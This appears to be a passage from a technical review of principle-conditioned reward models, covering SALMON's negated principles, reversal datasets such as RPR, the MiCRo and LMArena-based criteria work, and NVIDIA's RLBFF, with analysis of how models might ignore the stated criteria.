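Sun and colleagues give three reasons for including negated principles. Negation makes the set of principles more diverse, improves the reward model's ability to interpret principles, and teaches the model to understand prohibitions, so that a developer can later forbid a particular behaviour in writing. They present the third as a finding. However, the paper has no ablation in which a reward model is trained on the same data without the negated principles, so how much negation contributed is unknown.

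The idea is plausible, because language models often handle negation badly without special training. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation still affected the models, which usually preferred the wrong answer less strongly than they did without the "not". Disabling some of their attention modules, the parts that move information between words, largely restored the correct preference. A reward model with the same weakness would score two responses closer together under a negated principle but still rank them in the same order.

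Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested negated criteria more directly. For 1,000 medical conversations, they kept each response fixed and reversed the criterion for judging it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have changed its verdict every time, but it did so in 16.8% of cases for responses written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another.

Negation is probably only part of the problem. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the same judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the generated responses and reversed criteria may also have been faulty. The judge was a small general-purpose model with no SALMON-style training, so the experiment shows the problem that such training is meant to fix, but not whether the training works.

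### The sign-reversal shortcut

A reward model can fit negated data without learning what any principle is about. It needs only a general quality score $q$ and a way to tell whether a principle sounds negative:

$$r(p,x,y) = s(p)\,q(x,y), \qquad s(p)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } p \text{ sounds negative}\\ +1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The 1,000 constructed pairs have a 90% agreement rate. If we add a copy of each pair with its principle negated and its label reversed, a model that ignores the principle can do no better than guess. But a sign-reversing model gets 900 of the original pairs and 900 of the copies right, so its lowest possible loss is 0.325, the same as a collapsed model's without the copies.

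Such a model has not collapsed by the strict definition, because its ranking does depend on the principle. If every replacement in a swap test were a negated principle, the model would pass with a flip rate of 100%. But it would still rank the thorough answer about autumn leaves first under "be concise".

SALMON's "Concise" principle shows how hard it is to correct this with negated data. In the positive version, the response should address the task efficiently and succinctly. In the negative version, it should "circumvent directly addressing the task", which is evasion rather than the long-windedness one would expect.

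In the first example pair, one response answers the question and the other dodges it. The direct answer should score higher under the positive principle, and the dodge should score higher under the negative one. A model that applies the principles gets both right, but so does a model that scores general quality and flips the sign when the principle is negative, so this pair can't distinguish the two models.

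The two answers about autumn leaves could distinguish a model that understands the negated sentence from one that only reverses the sign, but the label is unreliable for pairs like this. If the judge prefers the short answer under "Concise", negation makes the thorough one the labelled winner. Neither answer is evasive, so a model that understood the negated sentence would have no reason to prefer either. The sign-reversing model picks the short answer and is rightly penalised. The model that understood the sentence is penalised too, unless it has learned from other examples that this sentence goes with longer responses.

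The best feature of SALMON's design is that it mixes positive and negated principles in one example, which makes sign reversal less effective. Suppose each example has three principles, each negated with probability one half and each equally likely to have the largest score difference. Suppose also that every positive principle agrees with general quality, which is the easiest case for sign reversal. A model that reverses its ranking whenever most of the principles are negated is then right 75% of the time. To do better, it has to predict which principle decides the label, and the surest way is to check the responses against each one. It could also improve somewhat by learning which of the ten principles usually show large differences.

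Reversal pairs built from two positive principles close the gap more directly. "Be concise" and "be thorough" both name good qualities, so $s(p)$ is $+1$ for both and the sign-reversing model can do no better than chance. SALMON's list included two suitable principles, "Concise" and "Comprehensive". But in the procedure Sun and colleagues describe, each prompt becomes a single training example, so the same two responses do not appear again under a competing principle.

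Principles about avoiding something cause a further difficulty. The training data that Wang and colleagues collected includes "avoidance of repetition", which sounds negative but usually favours the generally better response. A model that reversed its ranking at the word "avoidance" would reward repetition. Five of SALMON's 14 principles for reinforcement learning contain "avoid" or "avoiding", so they carry the same risk. A subtler shortcut would get these right by reversing the ranking only when the principle calls for bad behaviour.

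### Principles added during reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that SALMON's reward model used its principles comes from new rules that Sun and colleagues wrote after training it. The rules prohibited self-praise, vague advice instead of a concrete solution, and teaching users more than they asked to learn. The researchers put these rules before the standard principles in the reward model's input.

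SALMON tested its reward model on self-praise. It took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and added a passage calling the response "helpful, natural, accurate, and safe", apparently to the response that people had rejected. With ordinary helpfulness principles, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.1% to 17.3%. With principles such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", accuracy on the same altered pairs was 89.8%. The new principles must therefore have changed the ranking in at least 72.5% of the pairs. A model that ignored its principles would have ranked every pair the same way both times.

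The same figures can be used to test for sign reversal, although the researchers did not use them that way. If a model reverses its ranking whenever a principle contains the word "avoid", every accuracy $a$ should become $1-a$. If it reverses its ranking only for principles that call for bad behaviour, the accuracies should stay the same, because a ban on self-praise calls for good behaviour.

| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy with self-praise added |
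|---|---|---|
| Measured, with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Predicted, if "avoid" reverses the ranking | 27.9% | 82.7% |
| Predicted, if only a call for bad behaviour does | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Measured, with principles against self-praise | 69.8% | 89.8% |

Neither version of the shortcut fits both measurements. The model kept nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary pairs and reversed its preferences on pairs with self-praise, as a model that understood the prohibition would. The 89.8% is well above 69.8%, so the model seems to have counted the praise against a response rather than just ignoring it.

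Another possible explanation is that any prohibition makes the model penalise whatever stands out, and the added passage stands out and is the same in every pair. Testing an unrelated prohibition, such as "avoid metric units", on the same pairs would settle this. Accuracy should then stay near 17%. Sun and colleagues report no such control.

SALMON's other comparison swaps one set of positive principles for another, so a reward model can't do well on it merely by reversing the sign of its score. Replacing helpfulness principles with harmlessness principles lowered accuracy on the helpfulness labels from 72.1% to 59.2% and raised it on the harmlessness labels from 64.1% to 71.2%. Both changes are in the right direction. But an earlier version of the reward model, trained only on the 320,000 ordinary comparisons, already scored 71.8% and 70.3% without any principles. Compared with that version,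 the right principles raised accuracy by less than a point on either test, and the wrong ones lowered it by 6 to 13 points. The earlier version never trained on the synthetic data, so these gaps don't measure exactly what the principles contributed.

The effect of the added principles on Dromedary-2 itself is harder to determine. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.91 to 7.37 during reinforcement learning, but a reward model that scored only general quality might have produced a similar gain. The reward also included a length term that no principle could alter. A 512-token response, for example, gained 2.5 points on general questions and lost 1 point on reasoning questions such as maths problems. That penalty would discourage over-teaching after a maths solution even if the reward model ignored the principle against it.

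In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the base LLaMA-2-70b model three times, with principles for helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. They then gave each version multiple-choice questions about all three qualities. On the harmlessness questions, the version trained for harmlessness scored 93% and the one trained for helpfulness scored 88%. On the helpfulness questions, the harmlessness version scored 86% and the helpfulness version scored 92%. A reward model that ignored the principles would have pushed all three versions the same way, so the results suggest that the principles did steer training. However, the test has only about 60 questions for each quality, so each of these gaps is a difference of three or four answers.

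## Reasonable Preference Reversal: pairs whose ranking depends on the stated criterion

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset that gives each pair of responses two criteria, one favouring each response. SALMON's training data, by contrast, never placed the same two responses under competing principles. The models they tested on RPR, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. But other researchers have since reused the dataset's design or built similar datasets.

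Pitis and colleagues split a preference judgment into two steps. Someone first settles on a context, such as who is asking and why, and then compares the responses in that context. If $c$ is a context, the preference with no context stated is an average:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c)$$

Suppose that 90% of the people who ask about autumn leaves want a thorough answer and 10% want a short one. The thorough answer is then chosen 90% of the time, and a model trained on those choices learns to score it higher. On this view, much of what looks like general quality is what the majority prefers. A developer who writes "be concise" has already chosen the criterion. The reward model only has to rank the answers by that criterion, which is the ability RPR tests.

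### A benchmark that a model can pass without the criterion

The new data was needed because a model can do well on an older benchmark, Preference Bench, without seeing the criteria. The benchmark contains 2,000 pairs of responses, each with a criterion. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, used it to test Prometheus-2, an open model that reads a criterion and two responses, writes a comparison and picks a winner. When Pitis and colleagues ran Prometheus-2 on the benchmark, its accuracy was 0.951 with the criteria and 0.950 without them.

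The difference is two pairs out of 2,000, and the standard error is about ten pairs. A model that ignored every criterion would produce this result, but so would a model that applied every criterion and nearly always chose the same response it would have chosen without it. Preference Bench can't distinguish the two models because its criteria are almost entirely redundant.

The redundancy probably comes from how Kim and colleagues built the pairs. They started from a collection in which each instruction had one criterion and five responses, scored from 1 to 5 under that criterion. They paired the five responses in all ten possible ways and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. Six of the ten pairs are at least two points apart. A response that earns a 5 on its criterion is usually good in general, and one that earns a 1 is usually bad. No pair appears again under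 a criterion that would reverse its label.

Kim and colleagues used two answers that both seem helpful to illustrate that the better response can depend on the criterion, but their benchmark contains few such cases. UltraRM, a reward model trained on preference data without criteria, scored 87.0% on the benchmark, slightly above a GPT-4 model's 85.5%. PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, scored 81.8%.

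Prometheus-2's training data has the same structure. It contains 200,000 pairs made from 20,000 instructions and 1,000 criteria, again with a single criterion for each group of five responses. If about 95% of those criteria also agree with general quality, using them would have improved the model's training accuracy very little. That would explain the results on Preference Bench, but it is an inference. Confirming it would require training a second copy of Prometheus-2 on the same pairs with the criteria shuffled.

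### Asking for nonsense and for bad ratings

To test whether models use the criterion at all, Pitis and colleagues wrote two adversarial criteria and tried them on Preference Bench. One calls for nonsense and random ratings, and the other calls for high ratings for bad examples. Against the original labels, a model that follows the first should score 0.5, and one that follows the second should score 0. The table includes Prometheus-2 and the reward model that Pitis and colleagues later fine-tuned on their own data.

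| Model | Accuracy when asked for random ratings | Accuracy when asked to rate bad examples highly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the criterion perfectly | 0.5 | 0 |
| As accurate as Prometheus-2, but ignores the criterion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prometheus-2 | 0.876 | 0.711 |
| Fine-tuned by Pitis and colleagues | 0.542 | 0.293 |

Prometheus-2 does not completely ignore the criterion. Its accuracy fell from 0.951 to 0.711 under the inverted criterion, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 24% of the pairs, and on at most 34%, since more changes would have produced more errors than it made. An ideal judge would have reversed its verdict on nearly all the pairs.

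Such odd instructions may not be a fair test. No developer wants a chatbot that writes badly on purpose, so a reward model does little harm if it still gives bad answers low scores. A judge might reasonably treat "rate bad examples highly" as a mistake in the prompt and judge as usual. Prometheus-2 was trained on 1,000 criteria that presumably all described something desirable, so its training did not prepare it for a criterion that calls for the opposite.

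The request for random ratings is also a weak test because a reward model that outputs one fixed number per response can't produce random ratings. It can score 0.5 only by ranking the responses on something unrelated to their quality. Strange text in the prompt might also cause this, so the fine-tuned model's 0.542 could mean either that it followed the request or that the text disrupted its scoring.

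The inverted criterion gives clearer evidence, since confusion alone would move accuracy towards 0.5 and not below it. The fine-tuned model scored 0.293, so it must have used the instruction on many pairs. But a model with the sign-reversal shortcut that SALMON's data allows would also score close to zero, so passing this test doesn't prove that a model follows ordinary criteria. Failing it may only show that the model resists absurd ones. A fairer test needs two criteria that a sensible person might hold.

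### Two reasonable criteria for every pair

Pitis and colleagues generated RPR with GPT-4 Turbo. It has 10,167 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, and each comes in two versions. The context is a criterion that names the quality to look for in one version, and a scenario from which the model has to infer what matters in the other. For the two answers about autumn leaves, "be concise" would be a criterion, and a parent replying to a small child at a bus stop would be a scenario. Scenarios test inference as well as whether the model uses the context, because a model can take a scenario into account and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

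One of the dataset's examples is about pineapple on pizza, a subject that suits a reversal because no fact settles it. If one response jokes about the topping and the other explains how sweet and salty flavours interact, a person who wants to be entertained should prefer the first, and a person who wants an explanation should prefer the second. Neither person is asking for a worse answer. It would be much harder to find two reasonable criteria that favour different responses to a question like "What is 17 times 24?"

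A model that doesn't see the context must rank the two responses the same way under both criteria. The correct ranking reverses, so the model is right once and wrong once. If the test includes both criteria for every pair, its accuracy is exactly 0.5, apart from tied scores. If the test instead uses one randomly chosen criterion for each of 1,000 pairs, its accuracy will be near 0.5, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Judging general quality better can't raise this accuracy. On Preference Bench, the same kind of model scores 0.95.

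Accuracy on RPR also limits how often a model can have ignored the criterion. Let $u$ be the share of pairs on which the model gives the same ranking under both criteria. It gets half of those judgments right, and at best all of the others. Its accuracy $A$ is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{u}{2} + (1-u) = 1 - \tfrac{u}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le 2(1-A)$$

An accuracy of 0.9 sounds high, but it leaves room for a model that ignores the criterion on one pair in five.

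People who checked the labels agreed with them at least 95% of the time. This is evidence that the reversals don't exist only in the judgment of GPT-4 Turbo, which produced both the material and the labels. The high agreement also suggests that the contrasts are easy to see, so the dataset probably contains few close calls, such as two fairly short answers where one is slightly shorter but leaves something out.

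When the two responses contrast clearly, a model could take a different shortcut and pick whichever one resembles the criterion, such as the response with jokes when the criterion is humour. This is close to what the developer wants for humour, but not for factual accuracy, because a response can sound scholarly and be wrong. A model that relied on resemblance would do well on RPR and would not be ignoring the criterion, but it might still judge accuracy poorly.

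### Fine-tuning on reversals

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on about 34,000 samples, mixing the reversal training pairs with UltraFeedback, a large set of general preferences. Accuracy on the criteria version of the RPR test rose from 0.867 to 0.985. On the datasets they tried, the fine-tuned model judged preferences in context better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, both much larger.

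The starting score of 0.867 means that, by the limit derived above, the model gave the same ranking under both criteria for at most 27% of pairs, so it was far from collapsed even before fine-tuning. This is probably because the criterion is part of the model's text input and resembles the instructions in ordinary prompts, such as "answer in two sentences". A reward model that has learned to check whether responses follow such instructions can treat the criterion the same way. After fine-tuning, the limit falls to 3% of pairs.

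A score of 0.985 leaves little room for improvement and probably overstates the model's ability. The training and test pairs came from the same generator, so they are likely to share its phrasing and its way of writing humorous or rigorous responses. The fine-tuned model matches GPT-4 Turbo's labels about as often as people do, or more often. Some of the last few points may come from learning patterns specific to that generator.

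The adversarial criteria are less similar to the training data. When told to rate bad examples highly, the model still preferred the better response in 29% of pairs, though its score was far lower than Prometheus-2's 0.711. RPR's criteria are all meant to be reasonable, so this behaviour seems to have carried over from training on a different kind of request.

Fine-tuning helped less on Multifaceted Bench. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced that benchmark to test chatbots. Lee, Park and colleagues took 315 instructions from five existing benchmarks and, with help from a language model, wrote three system messages for each. Each system message, which is text a developer places before the user's request, described what a particular user values. Human annotators checked the 945 results, and 921 remained after the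 weak ones were removed.

The messages are more complicated than a typical criterion. Lee and colleagues combined values from four areas: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. One example asks the chatbot to be a Python mentor who gives code immediately, assumes the reader knows the basics, offers several solutions and respects a code of ethics. Two responses can differ on only one of these qualities. That may be why training on clear contrasts helped less, although the longer format may also have contributed.

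Lee and colleagues built their training data in another way that keeps a model from succeeding on general quality alone. For each of about 66,000 instructions, they had GPT-4 Turbo write three responses, each following a different system message. They then chose one message, labelled the response written for it as the winner, and used a response written for another message as the loser. Because any of the three messages could have been chosen, the winners should be no better on average than the losers in general quality. A model that never saw the message would therefore do no better than chance on new pairs.

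But each pair appears only once, with one label, so a large model could still memorise the winners during training, as in the constructed example, and never learn to use the message. RPR prevents this by including each pair twice, with one criterion that favours the first response and another that favours the second. The drawback is that both criteria must be reasonable for the same two responses, while Lee and colleagues needed only a response that suited its own message.

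Training on unusual preferences can damage a model's general judgment, as it did in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. Mixing in general preferences, as Pitis and colleagues did, is a natural precaution. In related work on chatbots, Lee and colleagues trained Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model, on their varied system messages, and it scored 4.0, 0.1 and 3.0 percentage points above Llama 3 8B Instruct on three benchmarks of general helpfulness. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that such training is compatible with good general performance.

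### Splitting the test by category removes its main safeguard

Several later papers use RPR to test personalisation. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, trained on part of it and reported accuracy in nine categories of criteria, including humour, clarity and scientific rigour. They mistakenly describe the response pairs as human-labelled, when GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset.

Reporting scores by category weakens the test. Within the humour category, the funnier response should nearly always win, so a model that always prefers jokes will score well there whatever the criterion is. It will fail only in the categories where jokes should lose. A model without the context is guaranteed to score 0.5 only when both halves of each reversal are scored together, so its score on one category, or its average over a selection of categories, can differ from 0.5.

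As one baseline, Shen and colleagues trained a single reward model on preferences from many dimensions mixed together, without stating which dimension applied. It scored 88% on humour, 87% on linguistic creativity and 84% on storytelling, but 42% on factual accuracy and 33% on scientific rigour. The model seems to have learned to score lively responses higher whatever the criterion. Someone who saw only the first three figures might have thought that it followed the criteria well.

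MiCRo handles the context in an unusual way. It trains several small scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model, so that each head can learn a different taste. A separate network, the router, reads the prompt and context and decides how much weight each head gets. The predicted probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x,c)\;\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

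where $r_k$ is the score from head $k$ and $f_k$ is its weight. The context affects the verdict through these weights. If they barely move when the criterion changes, the model is ignoring it, and a developer can see this without running any responses through the model. The price is that the model can only blend the tastes its heads have learned. A criterion unlike any of them will get a poor approximation.

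Shen and colleagues trained the router on 50 examples with contexts for each category, 450 in total. Average accuracy across the nine categories was 82%, compared with 66% for the single reward model and 78% for a mixture with fixed weights. The fixed mixture doesn't adapt to anyone's criterion, so most of the gain over the single model, 12 of the 16 points, came from having several heads.

The starting data also mattered a lot. When Shen and colleagues trained the single reward model on a collection of general preferences instead, it scored 80% on the same categories, and the full MiCRo system trained on that collection scored 81%. The single model did well on both humour (94%) and scientific rigour (93%), which would be surprising if it always preferred the same kind of response. It may have picked up the criterion from the prompt, where the researchers placed contextual information. The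 humour and rigour criteria may also seldom favour different responses in the same pair. Accuracy by category can't distinguish these explanations, so they would need to be tested by swapping the criterion on each pair.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) also uses RPR. It splits a reward model's preferences into directions and tests them on five RPR categories. Each category has only a little over 80 examples, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Here too, a direction that does well on humour may simply favour jokes.

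### Reversals from real disagreements

RPR's responses and criteria are synthetic, so the reversals might be cleaner than those that arise in practice. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) instead used real choices, taking 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people ask a question and pick the better of two chatbots' answers. They kept creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators checked a sample of 50 and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

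For each comparison, Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest some criteria that favour the first answer and others that favour the second. Each comparison then became two examples with opposite labels, one agreeing with the person's original choice and one contradicting it. The dataset has 95,511 distinct criteria, compared with the 250 principles that Jia and colleagues attribute to earlier work. The criteria that supported people's choices weren't recognisably different as a group from those that opposed them, so a model can't guess the label from the criterion alone.

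They fine-tuned models on these examples and compared them with general-purpose language models used as judges. The table gives results on topics absent from training. Its last column, derived by the same reasoning as for RPR, gives the largest possible share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same under both sets of criteria.

| Model | Accuracy when the criteria support the person's choice | Accuracy when they oppose it | Verdicts that stayed the same, at most |
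|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned with criteria | 97.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned without criteria | 64.6% | 35.4% | 100% |

All three general-purpose judges did worse when the criteria opposed the person's choice, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, at nearly 12 points. Fine-tuning removed the gap. The three judges are now more than a year old, and the differences between them matter less than that a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on suitable data, beat the best of them.

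The bottom row shows the results of fine-tuning the model without the criteria. Its average has to be 50%, for the same reason as on RPR, so only the separate figures are informative. On new topics, this fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with people's choices from 59.5% to 64.6%. On a second test set, with types of criteria that were absent from training, agreement fell from 65.1% to 62.3%. Jia and colleagues conclude from the limited gain and the loss that their data contains no superficial biases for a model to learn. This evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one training method.

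The gaps in the table probably understate how strongly the judges favour their own preferences. The person's choice is a poor guide to what a given judge would prefer. Without criteria, Qwen3-4B agreed with it only 59.5% of the time, so many of the pairs in the "oppose" column actually suit the judge's taste. Suppose its accuracy depends only on whether the criteria agree with its own unprompted preference. Write $\alpha$ for its accuracy when they agree and $\beta$ for its accuracy when they conflict:

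$$0.595\,\alpha + 0.405\,\beta = 0.862, \qquad 0.405\,\alpha + 0.595\,\beta = 0.786$$

The solution is $\alpha \approx 1.02$ and $\beta \approx 0.62$. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the assumption can't be exactly right. But the solution suggests that a gap of under 8 points in the table could come from a gap of nearly 40 points between pairs that suit the judge and pairs that don't.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) measures this second kind of gap on a benchmark covering several media. It records each model's preference without a criterion, then separates the examples whose correct answer matches that preference from those where it conflicts. On the conflicting examples, accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This split follows the definition of collapse closely because it uses the model's own ranking as the baseline, but it somewhat exaggerates the problem.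 A model's preference without a criterion is more likely to conflict with the correct answer on pairs the model misjudges, for instance because it misses a detail in an image, and those pairs would be hard under any criterion.

#### Mixed criteria and single scores

RPR tests one clear standard at a time, but a real user might want detail, a light tone and short paragraphs from the same response. Jia and colleagues tested such combinations on the examples that oppose the person's choice. They replaced some criteria with ones favouring the other answer, but kept enough of the originals that the correct label should stay the same. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1%, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 97.5% to 93.5%. A version trained without such altered examples scored 89.5%.

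This test is harder to pass by matching a single phrase to a single response, because both responses now match something in the criteria. However, Jia and colleagues treat all criteria as equally important and assume that the majority decides the label, so someone who cares most about one of the replaced criteria could reasonably disagree with the label.

The kind of model mattered as much as the data. The fine-tuned model in the table reads both answers together and picks one. Jia and colleagues also trained a version with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each answer separately. Its accuracy was 78.4% when the criteria supported the person's choice and 76.0% when they opposed it. The small gap means that people's general preferences had little influence on its scores. It was a weaker judge overall, and did worse than the same language model without fine-tuning.

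Jia and colleagues suggest that many criteria only make sense as comparisons. Whether a response is "detailed", for example, depends on the alternative. Pitis and colleagues' reward model reached 0.985 on RPR, so a model of that type can sometimes handle such criteria. The contrasts in RPR may be stark enough for a model to judge each response separately, while two acceptable answers from LMArena often differ by less. Developers usually need separate scores for reinforcement learning, which limits how much they can expect from the better results in practice.

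People on LMArena made the choices in this dataset, but the criteria are still synthetic, and nobody asked those people what they had been looking for. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both answers, so each is likely to mention exactly the feature that separates the two. A criterion that a user writes in advance might be irrelevant to both answers, or might favour each in a different respect.

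Jia and colleagues' leaderboard comes closer to that situation. They wrote a few criteria in advance and used the fine-tuned model to rank 12 chatbots by each. DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last under a preference for in-depth analysis, and the two changed places under a preference for concise, readable responses. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.83, where −1 would be a complete reversal. A collapsed model would have produced the same list twice. The criteria clearly changed which chatbots won, though the result doesn't show that each verdict was right, and length is an easy feature to detect.

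*DyCoRM* (2026) applies the same idea to images. Its benchmark for models that judge text-to-image output gives priority to pairs whose ranking can change with the criterion. The paper also recommends reporting what proportion of the test consists of such reversals. With that figure for Preference Bench, users would have known that a score of 0.951 was almost no evidence of whether the judge had read the criterion.

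## RLBFF: principles taken from human feedback, and a benchmark that an ordinary reward model nearly matches

GPT-4 Turbo wrote RPR's criteria to produce reversals. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA instead took principles from comments that people had written about chatbots' responses, a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF). Their data therefore contains conflicts only where the comments happened to produce them. Their main model scored 91.6% on PrincipleBench, a benchmark they built to test whether reward models follow principles. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model given no principles scored 89.5%.

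### From a comment to a yes or a no

The comments come from an existing NVIDIA dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three comments on each response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, asked annotators to write 2 to 10 sentences about each response's overall helpfulness, starting with a set phrase such as "The response is mostly helpful". Annotators were not asked to comment separately on clarity or accuracy, and those who mentioned either were usually explaining their overall verdict.

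For RLBFF, the language model DeepSeek V3 read each comment and listed the principles the annotator had applied. It had to quote the supporting words and mark each principle "yes", "no" or "partially". In one example, an annotator says some corrected code meets the user's requirements but needs more inline comments. This gives two labels: "yes" for following the requirements and "no" for including inline comments.

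The reward model is a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It reads the conversation and the response, then a question asking whether the response satisfies a principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", which is the logarithm of the odds that the response satisfies the principle if those two answers take up nearly all the probability. In an example on the released model's information page (NVIDIA, 2025), the prompt is "What is 1+1?" and the principle is "correctness". The right answer scores 4.875, or odds of about 131 to 1, and "1+1=3" scores −4.875. A collapsed model would produce much the same scores. Scoring both answers under "politeness" would be more informative, because the gap should nearly disappear if the model follows the principle.

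In the example about inline comments, the same response satisfies one principle and fails another. A yes/no model needs such responses in its training data. They work like reversal pairs, because a model that ignores the principle must give "Yes" the same probability under both principles, and memorising the response doesn't help. The more responses with mixed verdicts the data contains, the better it protects against collapse.

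### How the filters affect collapse

Removing the "helpfulness" principles, which came from the set opening phrase, should make the labels depend a little less on general quality. But they were only 4.5% of the raw principles, and general quality also affects the remaining labels. An annotator who starts with "The response is mostly helpful" will probably go on to praise its accuracy and clarity.

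A further 13.8% of the principles had the verdict "partially", and the researchers dropped these because the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. This made the remaining labels cleaner, but it may have removed some useful conflicts between a principle and overall quality, since "partially clear" is a natural way to describe a good response with one weakness. It is unknown how often partial verdicts went with high overall ratings.

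The consensus filter removed the most data. It kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same response had named a similar one. The researchers turned each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two principles as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the three annotators' versions left 33,000, of which 1,414 are distinct.

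Requiring annotators to agree removes unusual judgments and some extraction mistakes. In a check of 126 extracted labels, at least two of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of them. If half of the remaining 11% had the wrong verdict, the error rate would be close to the 5% assumed in the constructed example, where nearly a third of the apparent conflicts were mistakes.

But the filter also removed most of the chances for mixed verdicts. The original 1.2 million principles averaged about five per comment. After filtering, the average was 1.27, evidently counting only comments with at least one principle left. At most 27% of those comments can therefore have two or more principles, and for some of these all the verdicts will be the same. Most responses have only one principle and one answer, which a model could memorise.

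The consensus filter probably also favours principles that track general quality. It keeps a principle only if three people each mention it when explaining their overall rating, and a reason all three give is likely to be what decided the rating. Wang and colleagues had already filtered the dataset in a similar way by keeping only the three annotators who agreed most about overall helpfulness. The most common words in the surviving principles are "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance".

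*HelpSteer2* (2024) describes an earlier dataset with numerical ratings and shows how closely some of these qualities correlate with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 would mean the two ratings rise and fall together exactly.

| Quality | Correlation with overall helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 |

A principle about length should therefore produce many conflicts, and one about correctness few. Annotators explaining an overall rating have little reason to mention length unless it is a problem. Still, with a correlation of 0.50, a clear response can often be worse overall, and the 1,414 principles include many less common ones. The filter's effect on the agreement rate is therefore a reasonable guess and has not been measured.

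Wang and colleagues also tested other similarity thresholds. Loosening the threshold to 0.7 kept 95,000 examples and lowered the model's score on JudgeBench, a test of judging correctness, from 76.3% to 72.3%. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, which kept 11,000 examples, the model scored 73.7%. They did not report PrincipleBench scores for these versions, so it is unclear whether a looser filter, which keeps more unusual principles, would make the model better at following them.

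### Balancing yes and no

After the researchers dropped the "partially" verdicts, 64.6% of the rest were "yes" and 35.4% were "no". Wang and colleagues argue that a lean towards "yes" does little harm because it shifts all the rewards by roughly the same amount. Their reinforcement learning algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, which cancels most of that shift.

They tested this by discarding examples at random until every principle had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. This left about 16,000 examples, just under half of the original dataset. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 83.6% to 81.5%, and accuracy on JudgeBench stayed at 76.3%. The smaller dataset may explain the fall.

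Balancing the "yes" and "no" labels for each principle stops a model from scoring well just by learning how often responses satisfy that principle. The model can still score well by judging general quality. Suppose half of all responses are good, and 90% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones satisfy any given principle. Exactly half of the labels for each principle are then "yes", but a model that ignores the principle and answers "yes" for every good response and "no" for every poor one is right 90% of the time.

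To make a model that ignores the principle fail, a developer would have to balance the verdicts so that responses at each level of general quality violate a given principle as often as they satisfy it. This is hard to do with natural comments about accuracy, because inaccurate responses are rarely good.

### Fixing the principle in training or at test time

Wang and colleagues compared the flexible model with versions that used a single principle. The table also includes a Bradley-Terry model from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained only on the multilingual part of the same data. RM-Bench counts a pair as easy when the better response is also longer or more heavily formatted, and as hard when the worse response is.

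| Model | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible principles | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| One principle in training ("helpfulness") | 79.9 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| One principle at test time only ("accuracy of information") | 81.9 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, all data | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, multilingual data only | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 69.4 |

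Training on many principles beat training on "helpfulness" alone by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 4.9 on JudgeBench. But the labels also differed, because the helpfulness model learned one overall verdict per response while the other model learned verdicts on particular qualities. More specific labels could make a model a better judge of correctness even if it never used the principle in its input. A control model trained on the same responses and verdicts, but with the principles shuffled, would separate the two effects. The paper does not include one.

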